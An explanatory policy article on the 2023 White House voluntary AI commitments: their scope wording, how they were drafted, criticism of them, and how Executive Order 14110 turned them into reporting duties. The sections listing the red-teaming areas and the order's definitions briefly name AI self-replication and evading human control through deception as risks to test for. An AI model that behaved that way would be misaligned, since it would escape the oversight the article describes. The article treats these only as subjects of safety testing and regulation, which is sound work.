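# The White House Voluntary AI Commitments of July 2023: From Company Practice to Executive Order and G7 Code

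## What the companies promised, and to which models it applied

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration on the testing, security and public reporting of AI systems. President Joe Biden announced them on 21 July 2023 alongside leaders from the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced eight more signatories on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024. By then, according to the White House (2024), an executive order had built on the promises of the other 15.

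In July 2023 the administration had no AI law to enforce, because Congress was still debating bills and Biden's executive order on AI safety was still in preparation. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the promises were meant as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. According to the Washington Times (2023), the administration also wanted to be seen taking action. In remarks published by the White House, Biden said on the day the promises were announced that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, quotes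 Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, as recalling that the administration followed the pledges with an order because it knew pledges alone would not be enough.

Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, two academics who spoke to Tech Brew (2023), doubted that much would come of the voluntary commitments. In the absence of a federal AI law, they pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, as an effective regulator. It had opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023. Tim Fist was more hopeful. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he wrote that seven companies might sound like few, but they included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build the strongest systems.

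The promises concern generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or video after training on very large amounts of data. Training sets a model's weights, which Fist describes as a software file containing a list of billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best of its time. Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. A watermark is a signal inside an image, video or recording that a detector can find. Provenance data serves the same purpose, but is a record of origin that travels with the file. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

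### The eight commitments

The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document that puts the promises under three headings.

| Heading | No. | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | Red-team models, inside the company and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns |
| Safety | 2 | Work toward sharing information on risks, and on attempts to get round safeguards, with companies and governments |
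| Security | 3 | Invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights |
| Security | 4 | Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws |
| Trust | 5 | Develop and deploy ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content, by watermark, provenance data or both |
| Trust | 6 | Publish reports on the abilities and limits of models, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses |
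| Trust | 7 | Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy |
| Trust | 8 | Develop and deploy frontier systems to help with society's greatest challenges |

A paragraph or two of detail follows each promise, and the detail varies a good deal in firmness. Commitment 1 is among the most specific. Companies undertake to draw on independent experts for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to give "significant attention" to five areas:

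- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Under commitment 3, only staff whose jobs require it may have access to model weights, and the company must run a programme to detect insider threats as strong as the one that protects its most valuable trade secrets. Under commitment 6, reports must cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, though a company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish.

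Other commitments are worded more loosely. Companies "work toward" information sharing, and they commit "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, with no indication of what would count as doing so. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the commitment on privacy and children the clearest example of vagueness in the text. They noted that moderating abusive images and monitoring young children's use of a chatbot might both protect children, but in very different senses.

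The White House also issued a fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet's summary is broader in places than the detailed commitments. According to the fact sheet, users will know "when content is AI generated", but the detailed text covers only sound and images, and excludes the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that this leaves out AI-written disinformation. They could not tell whether the reason was technical or political. The fact sheet also mentions releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but the detailed text has no such line.

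### How long the promises last

Two clauses at the top of the document determine when the promises apply. In the expiry clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

Almost every part of that sentence is open to argument. It expresses an intention, which is weaker than an undertaking. "Regulations" might mean only federal rules, or it might include state or European statutes. The sentence does not specify how much overlap "substantially" requires, or whether a law on a single subject, such as watermarking, would end one promise or all eight. It also does not say whether an executive order could end the commitments or keep them in effect, and as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody undid them when Biden's order was rescinded in January 2025.

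### Which models the July text covered

Under the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The opening condition limits only five of the eight promises. Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, on red-teaming, weights, bounties, labelling and public reports, each contain the words "within scope" or "in scope". The promises on information sharing, societal research and society's greatest challenges do not, so they applied to a company whatever it built. On the day of the announcement, the other five covered no product then on sale, as Fist noted in the CNAS commentary. He wrote that they excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4 and, it seemed,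 narrow-purpose systems without GPT-4's breadth.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

If a mid-sized company released a language model in 2024 that was more powerful than its own previous best but less powerful than GPT-4, the July wording would not commit the company to red-teaming, a public report or a bounty. The September wording would require all three, because it compares a new model only with the company's own previous best.

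Inflection, a July signatory, came very close to this case. On 7 March 2024 it launched a new model for its chatbot Pi. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance, against about 72% for the older Inflection-1. VentureBeat also reported that it still lagged behind GPT-4. On those figures, Inflection-2.5 was the company's best model to date but fell outside the clause Inflection had signed. The full set of promises would have applied to the same release from a company that signed in September. However, the 94% is Inflection's own average over tests it selected, and neither version of the commitments defines "overall more powerful" or specifies which tests to use or who judges the result.

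### Whether the bar moves

The word "current" in the July clause may refer to July 2023 or to the date of each release. Under the first reading, developers compare every new release with the same five listed models. Under the second, the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a better model.

The difference between the two readings began to matter within months. VentureBeat described Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the first model to beat GPT-4. Willison (2024), a programmer who keeps a running log of AI releases, counted four models in GPT-4's class in March 2024, up from none a month earlier. A model released later that year that beat GPT-4 but lost to Claude 3 Opus would be in scope on only one of the readings.

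| Model released in mid-2024 | July wording, bar fixed at July 2023 | July wording, bar rising | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the company's last model, not GPT-4 | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Beats the company's last model and GPT-4, not Claude 3 Opus | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Beats every released model | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The list of named models favours the fixed reading, since a list of products dates quickly and makes most sense as a snapshot. The phrase "industry frontier" favours the rising one. Ee and O'Brien took the clause as a definition of frontier models, and a frontier normally moves as the best models improve. A fixed bar would in time extend the promises to almost every new general-purpose model, including small and cheap ones. A rising bar would limit them to models that surpassed the current best, so they would not apply to a model that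 only matched the leader. The White House did not clarify the point in either document.

The September clause also contains the word "current", but the ambiguity matters less there because each new flagship model is in scope on both readings. However, the September clause compares a model with those the company has "produced", which could include unreleased ones, while the July clause compares it with released models. Read literally, the September clause would allow a company with a stronger model in-house to release a weaker one without any of the model-specific promises applying to it, even if the weaker one led the market.

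### What else changed in September

The titles of the eight commitments are the same in both versions, word for word, and so is the expiry clause. Besides the scope, the September text differs in these ways:

- Red-teaming and the forum for sharing information must operate "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations".
- Companies need to attend to the five areas of risk in commitment 1 only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".
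- The introduction recognises that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in building and running a system, and that the priority of each risk depends on what the system can do.
- The subject is now "generative AI (foundation) model technology", a foundation model being a general model on which others build products.

The new scope clause widened the commitments, but the new qualifications loosened them. A September signatory with a customer service model could decide that biological weapons were irrelevant and skip that test. The July text gave signatories no such option for models in scope. Both changes were most likely made because of who was signing. Several of the September companies, including Palantir and Salesforce, were not competing to build the next GPT-4, and the July clause would have required very little of them. Wang and colleagues still found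 the commitments a poor fit, since promises to protect model weights meant little to signatories that largely do not develop models.

It is unclear whether the seven July companies moved to the September wording. Neither the September text nor the accompanying announcement addresses this, and the 2024 announcement of Apple's signature does not indicate which version Apple signed. Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by scoring every company on its flagship model.

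### What the text leaves out

Neither version has a deadline, a monitor or a penalty, although the companies were to start "immediately", according to the fact sheet. On the first day O'Brien and Miller reported that some commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies have to publish only the reports in commitment 6, which must also describe their red-teaming procedures. The public would therefore be unable to tell whether a signatory had kept its promise on insider threats. Fist wanted ways for companies to prove that they had met particular commitments, especially on security, where he saw a large gap between complying on paper and doing enough.

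Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to launch a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. A company could find a serious flaw, describe it in its report, release the model anyway and still comply with the wording of the commitments.

The opening page of the July document calls the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In an interview with VentureBeat, Paul Barrett of New York University also welcomed them as a first step and urged Congress to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce them.

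### Timeline

- **May 2023:** Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **21 July 2023:** The first seven companies make the commitments.
- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies sign a revised text.
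- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and the G7 countries publish a code of conduct for AI developers.
- **26 July 2024:** Apple becomes the sixteenth signatory.
- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes the order.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six AI companies, five of them signatories of the 2023 commitments, sign a new voluntary accord, which Sanger describes as a close echo of Biden's.

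## How the text was drafted, and how much of it was already practice

### From the May meeting to the July text

Officials and companies produced the commitments in about eleven weeks. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The news agency AFP reported that the White House feared companies were "running blindly" into a technology that could do serious harm (*White House summons tech giants over AI dangers*, Space War, 2023). The companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats, according to the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces. Ee and O'Brien also mention that the government briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity because officials feared that China or another adversary would try to steal their models. Commitment 3, on protecting model weights, addresses the same risk of theft.

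Buchanan described the next step in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), a podcast recorded in June 2024. Officials called in the chief executives in May 2023 to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. "We then worked with them on those commitments," he said, and the companies came back in July with the result. On this account, the administration had the idea and the two sides worked out the content together. During the talks, in June 2023, Buchanan went from director for technology and national security on the National Security Council to the White House's special adviser on AI. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was the public face of the effort. He and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also convened the second group of companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence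 Companies* (2023).

On the eve of the announcement, Gulf News reported, based on a draft of the White House document, that the commitments would expire when Congress passed legislation on the same issues. The published clause refers to "regulations" and does not mention Congress. Either someone broadened the clause at a late stage, or the reporter paraphrased it loosely. Gulf News also expected pledges from the four companies that had attended the May meeting. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which had not attended, signed as well, and it is unclear when they joined the talks.

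Beyond this, most claims about authorship are inference. The White House has not published the drafts, so nobody outside the talks can tell who proposed the scope clause or who softened the wording on information sharing. Some parts can be traced. Buchanan called the public reports in commitment 6 "a big idea that came out of civil society". Commitment 2 mentions the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the government's standards agency, NIST, had issued in January 2023. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* notes that the commitments correspond with that framework. Other phrases, such as "existing bug bounty programs", clearly come from the companies' own practice.

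Buchanan's own book, *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026), may fill some of the gaps when it comes out on 10 November 2026. Its publisher says it will describe private briefings in which AI chief executives warned about their own creations. Buchanan's co-author, Tantum Collins, also worked at the White House.

Representatives of the seven companies met privately with Biden on 21 July. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists them by name. Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman. Google and Meta sent their presidents of global affairs, Microsoft and OpenAI their presidents, and Amazon the head of its cloud business. Two of the seven representatives, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, also signed the 2026 accord.

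### What each side wanted

The administration wanted to act before Congress could. In a June 2023 podcast interview quoted by Gulf News, Zients said of regulation that "here we cannot afford to wait a year or two". According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), the proposals in Congress that July included a bill on AI and biosecurity, a No Robot Bosses Act and a draft plan for companies to certify their own systems.

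Officials also had few legal powers in the meantime. Buchanan said in June 2024 that the government had no authority to require more secure AI systems, or to make companies tell the public what data they trained on. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, he traced this weakness to funding. The Defense Department had paid for nuclear technology, the early internet and radar, so the government understood and could shape them. Private investors paid for modern AI, which left the government with "very little control over what companies put out".

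Because the commitments were public, officials could hold companies to them. When the podcast host asked Buchanan whether companies sent their safety reports to the White House first, he said no, because these were "commitments to the public as well as to the president". Anyone could read the reports and judge the companies by them. Zients had gone further in 2023, promising to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, found no exact plan for doing so, and Zients added that legislation was necessary.

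Officials sometimes described the promises as firmer than they were. Buchanan told the podcast that all the companies had agreed to independent red-teaming before releasing their systems to the public. Commitment 1 calls for independent experts on major releases, but it does not require them to finish their work before launch.

The companies' aims are harder to document. They had asked for the cybersecurity meeting, and a number of technology executives had already called for regulation, according to KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards*. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published commitments that went beyond the White House text. Ee and O'Brien point to a more practical benefit, which is that the White House's endorsement of information sharing could ease researchers' worry that antitrust law might stop competing companies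 from cooperating on safety.

Signing also gave the companies a place in later lawmaking. The White House introduced the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so the signatories were helping to write a starting point for law. In mid-2024, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quoted Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of public policy at Amazon, as saying the commitments had "served as a foundation" for the company's work with policymakers and with governments around the world. It is reasonable to guess that the companies entered the talks seeking this influence, but Kellogg was describing the outcome, not the companies' motives.

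### The objection that companies were already doing it

Critics of voluntary agreements often object that companies promise only what they already do. If that was true in July 2023, the companies received a White House ceremony for listing their existing practices.

The objection is difficult to test because companies published little about their internal practices before the announcement. Some phrases in the text do imply that a practice already existed, or that it did not. Later conduct is also evidence, since a company that was still not doing something a year later was probably not doing it in July 2023 either. *Transformer* provides some evidence of this kind, mostly from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed companies' safety work for the AI Lab Watch project.

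| No. | Promise | Position in July 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming | Practised by some | OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but a year after the commitments Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, according to Transformer |
| 2 | Information sharing | New for most | Companies promised to "establish or join" a forum, and four of them founded one five days later |
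| 3 | Protecting weights | Common, at least on paper | The required standard is the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets |
| 4 | Rewards for reporting flaws | Practised by some | Companies may simply add AI systems to "existing bug bounty programs" |
| 5 | Labelling AI-made content | New for most | The duty covers systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed" |
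| 6 | Public reports | Practised by some | OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | Common | The promise to empower "trust and safety teams" assumes that companies had such teams |
| 8 | Society's greatest challenges | Common | Building frontier systems was already the signatories' business |

The objection is strongest for commitments 7 and 8, which asked for little beyond work the companies would have done anyway. It is also fairly strong for commitment 3, although no outsider could check how well any company guarded its weights. It is weakest for commitments 2 and 5. Companies already met in general bodies such as the Partnership on AI, but the text called for a narrower forum on frontier safety that could also handle attempts to get round safeguards.

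Red-teaming, flaw reporting and public reports were all in use before companies applied them to dangerous abilities in AI models. Technology companies had long paid outsiders who found software bugs, but *Transformer* reported in 2024 that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta still excluded cases where someone got a chatbot to help with something harmful. Stein-Perlman argued that the commitment's wording was so vague that a bounty programme with these exclusions arguably complied. So even where the White House was asking for something new, a company could often satisfy the wording of the promise with its existing practices. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which it said could count as a precursor to self-replication.

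A promise to keep doing something can still have value. No law required OpenAI to publish a system card with its next model, but having promised the president to do so would make it more embarrassing to stop. Under the commitments, every signatory also agreed to adopt practices that only some had followed. As evidence of their effect, Buchanan cited the lengthy testing reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published with each major release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, was less impressed, telling *Transformer* that outsiders did not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

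In September 2026, AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary on the new accord, raised a stronger form of the objection. It argued that every signatory already operated all four layers of safety controls that the accord recommends, and that the accord asked for less than the signatories had publicly demanded. The 2023 text does somewhat better on the same test, because labelling and threat sharing were not yet routine at the time.

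### What the drafters left out

Most of the gaps in the text concern issues on which the signatories disagreed. Ee and O'Brien's first example is the open release of model weights. Meta lets users download and modify some of its most advanced models, and had released Llama 2 this way three days before the White House announcement. Most other signatories kept their weights private, sometimes citing the danger of misuse. Supporters of open release say it makes companies more accountable and lets many outsiders look for safety problems. Opponents prefer controlled access because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Each position also serves some companies' commercial interests.

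Commitment 3 avoids the dispute by covering only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign without changing its policy and OpenAI could sign without endorsing it. A company might have refused to sign a stricter text, but no participant has confirmed that this is why the commitment left the question open.

The second gap is the lack of a formal link between testing and release. For example, Ee and O'Brien mention that the text has no rule requiring companies to brief senior managers on red-teaming results before deciding to launch. The companies kept full control over that decision. They partly addressed this gap in May 2024, when, according to *Transformer*, they promised to write policies on how they would assess risk and the thresholds at which they would act to reduce it.

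The third is AI-written text. Ee and O'Brien note technical barriers to watermarking it and regard its omission as a national security concern.

On the first day, Axios noted other missing subjects: action on privacy rights, openness about training data, payment for people whose copyrighted work is in that data, and AI's effect on jobs. The text mentions privacy and worker training but sets no measurable duty on either. It does not mention training data or copyright, the subjects on which a promise might have cost the companies most. Buchanan said in 2024 that companies were disclosing more about training data than a year earlier, and that only Congress could decide what the government might compel.

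### Whether companies should draft their own rules

Buchanan's railway example is one of the better arguments for drafting rules with industry. At the CSIS event, he said that early railways had many accidents until companies and government developed safety standards together, after which accidents fell and trains ran faster. He took this as evidence that light, usually non-regulatory standards can speed up a technology. The history only partly supports him, because Congress made automatic couplers and power brakes compulsory in 1893.

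Expertise was another argument for the commitments, since companies knew more about frontier models than officials did. Agreement among the companies was also hard to get. The column in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* described some of the seven as "bitter rivals" and counted any agreement between them as progress. Several people told *Transformer* that voluntary commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see a prototype of a rule in use. Brandie Nonnecke, who had also voiced doubts, supported the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), though she conceded that it was easy to call them weak, vague and late when the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive law. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought they were a valuable first step, provided that binding regulation followed.

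Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with a financial stake belonged in the discussion, but "they should not be leading the conversation". The White House had held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, and at least one idea in the text came from civil society. But by Buchanan's account, officials worked on the commitments with the companies. James Steyer, who runs the children's media charity Common Sense Media, doubted that the companies would keep their promises, given the technology industry's record on voluntary pledges.

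Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, feared that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves while "the newcomers don't have a say". This is not a very persuasive complaint about the commitments alone, because they placed no duty on companies that did not sign, and the July scope clause exempted the makers of weaker models from most of the specific promises. The eight companies that joined in September also got a revised text, although two of them, Nvidia and IBM, were long-established. Menaldo's worry is more serious if lawmakers later copy the text, because large companies would then have chosen the standard and prepared for it before anyone else had to comply.

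The 2026 accord has revived the argument. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported for Bloomberg that the accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify" its recommendations. A commentary in AI Central describes codification as the main benefit to the companies, since they would have written the rules in advance. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson sees the leading companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through the cost of compliance.

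David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defends the accord with much the same argument Zients used in 2023. He wrote on social media that it was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Buchanan, who has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that AI's rapid progress had made it even clearer that the federal government would need to act again.

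## How Executive Order 14110 turned promises into reporting duties

On 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies made their commitments, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also applied to companies. In it, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming.

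A president needs a statute to create duties for private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry would supply what the military needed. He used section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president demand information from anyone, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", where he thinks it necessary to administer the Act. That includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. This power is milder than the Act's best-known one, in Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. The Commerce Department explained its use of section 705 in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

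The Act also carries criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A developer that ignored a demand under the Act therefore risked prosecution, rather than just the bad publicity a signatory risked by breaking a voluntary commitment.

### The models and computers covered

The commitments applied to models that were stronger than some other model. The order instead used a legal term, "dual-use foundation model", which depends on the harm a model could do. Under section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model:

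- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means without human labels;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification.

The section gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from using these abilities.

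A developer cannot be sure whether a model meets the last condition until it has tested the model. The order therefore set an interim threshold based on computing power, which a company can estimate before training starts. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them.

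Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In September 2024, Commerce cited Epoch's work and wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch puts Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold.

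The reporting duty therefore covered almost no models on sale while the order was in force, and applied mainly to the next generation. Grok-3 came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order, but xAI must have planned the training, and probably done most of it, while the order was in force. Although xAI had not signed the commitments, the order would still have applied to it, because a duty under the Act does not depend on a company's agreement.

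Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model that used 5 × 10^25 operations and gave real help with biological weapons would meet the definition in section 3(k) but fall outside the interim test. A harmless model that used 2 × 10^26 operations would have to be reported. The July commitments covered some models that the interim test missed. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was in scope if, as VentureBeat reported, it beat GPT-4, but Commerce's assessment of the models then in use suggests it was probably below the order's threshold.

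Section 4.2 also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The voluntary commitments had not mentioned such clusters. The interim threshold covered machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of the theoretical maximum, so five weeks is more realistic.

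Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites a maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, which puts the cluster threshold at about 50,000 chips. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the maximum is about half. The order did not specify which figure to use. Commerce's proposed rule added the words "without sparsity", which raised the threshold to roughly 100,000 chips.

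### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) lists three subjects, in parts A to C. Part A covers any current or planned work on training or producing a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and cyber protections for the training process. No company had promised to tell the government about a model before training it. The closest commitment is the third, which is about protecting the weights that training produces. Part A also covers the security of the training process itself, which an intruder might tamper with.

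Part B matches commitment 3 much more closely. It required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights of any dual-use foundation model, and what they were doing to protect those weights. Unlike commitment 3, Part B set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. But Part B would have allowed officials to compare companies' security measures, which commitment 3 let companies keep private. It also applied to all weights of such models, not only the "proprietary and unreleased" ones in the commitment.

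Under Part C companies had to report the results of red-teaming and what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards. The tests were to follow guidance from NIST. Until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had carried out on these four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use;
- finding and exploiting flaws in software;
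- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

This list is clearly based on Commitment 1, since its last three items match three of the commitment's five areas of risk. The order narrowed the weapons category from biological, chemical and radiological to biological alone. It also dropped the fifth area, societal risks such as bias and discrimination, although its general definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

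The interim wording of Part C applied to "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". It did not require a company to conduct any, so a developer that had run no tests on biological weapons had nothing to report about them. The order also gave Commerce no power to delay or block a release because of what a report contained. Ee and O'Brien had criticised the commitments for not linking test results to launch decisions, and the order did not add that link. Even so, the duty to report probably gave companies some reason to test, because a developer would have found it awkward to tell the government that it had run no tests on biological weapons.

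### Testing guidance, labels and open weights

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming. NIST also had to produce two companion documents, one applying its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and one on secure software development. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. In Commitment 1, companies had promised to red-team but had not agreed on a common method, so each could decide what counted as a test. The NIST guidelines were voluntary, but under Part C a company's compulsory report would have to use them. If both provisions had worked as planned, the government would have received results it could compare across companies.

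Section 4.5, on synthetic content, covered the same subject as commitment 5 but gave the work to federal agencies and did not require companies to label anything. Commerce had 240 days to report on existing methods for labelling, detecting and tracing AI-made content, then 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label the government's own content. If both had used their full time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

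Section 4.5 is broader than commitment 5. The order's definitions of synthetic content and watermarking both include text, and Ee and O'Brien had named AI-written text as a gap in the commitments. The section also required Commerce to study ways to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent, neither of which commitment 5 mentions.

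Section 4.6 left open whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models, a question the signatories had avoided. It acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as security risks, including the removal of a model's safeguards, and required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days.

### What changed between the promises and the order

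| No. | Promise | Nearest provision of the order | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models | 4.1(a)(ii) and 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Must report test results, but need not test |
| 2 | Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4.2(a) | Must report to the government, with no duty to share with other companies |
| 3 | Protect model weights | 4.2(a)(i)(B) | Must report its protections, with no minimum standard |
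| 4 | Reward outsiders who find flaws | None | No duty |
| 5 | Label AI-made sound and images | 4.5 | No duty |
| 6 | Publish reports on models | 4.2(a)(i)(C), in part | Must send confidential reports to the Commerce Department |
| 7 | Research societal risks | Sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy | Mostly indirect, through agencies |
| 8 | Help with society's greatest challenges | 5.2 | Access to grants and research programmes |

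The change to commitment 6 matters most to outsiders. Only officials saw what companies submitted under the order, because Commerce treated all of it as confidential and the Act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. A researcher who wanted to know whether OpenAI had tested a model for self-replication still had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to publish. The reporting duties left out bug bounties altogether, possibly because bounties depend on companies inviting outsiders in, and a power to gather information does little to make companies do that.

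The order also covered many subjects that the commitments did not. Its principles addressed collective bargaining, surveillance at work, and discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. They also committed the government to training its staff in AI and managing the risks of its own AI use. Other sections dealt with visas for AI researchers, patents, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The order assigned societal risks, the subject of commitment 7, to agencies, which could act on them under existing civil rights and consumer protection law.

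Section 4.2(c) used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to address foreign use of American cloud computing. Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines. Biden based the section on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

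### What the agencies carried out

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Act in this way, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The law firm's summary also mentions information on who owns the data fed into a model, but the order covers ownership of the weights, not the data, so it did not fill the gap on training data that Axios had noticed in the commitments.

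Commerce later wrote that it had collected information from companies through the survey, but it did not publish the answers or name the companies. The public record of these first reports therefore shows only that the government received the kind of information the order required, not what the companies were doing.

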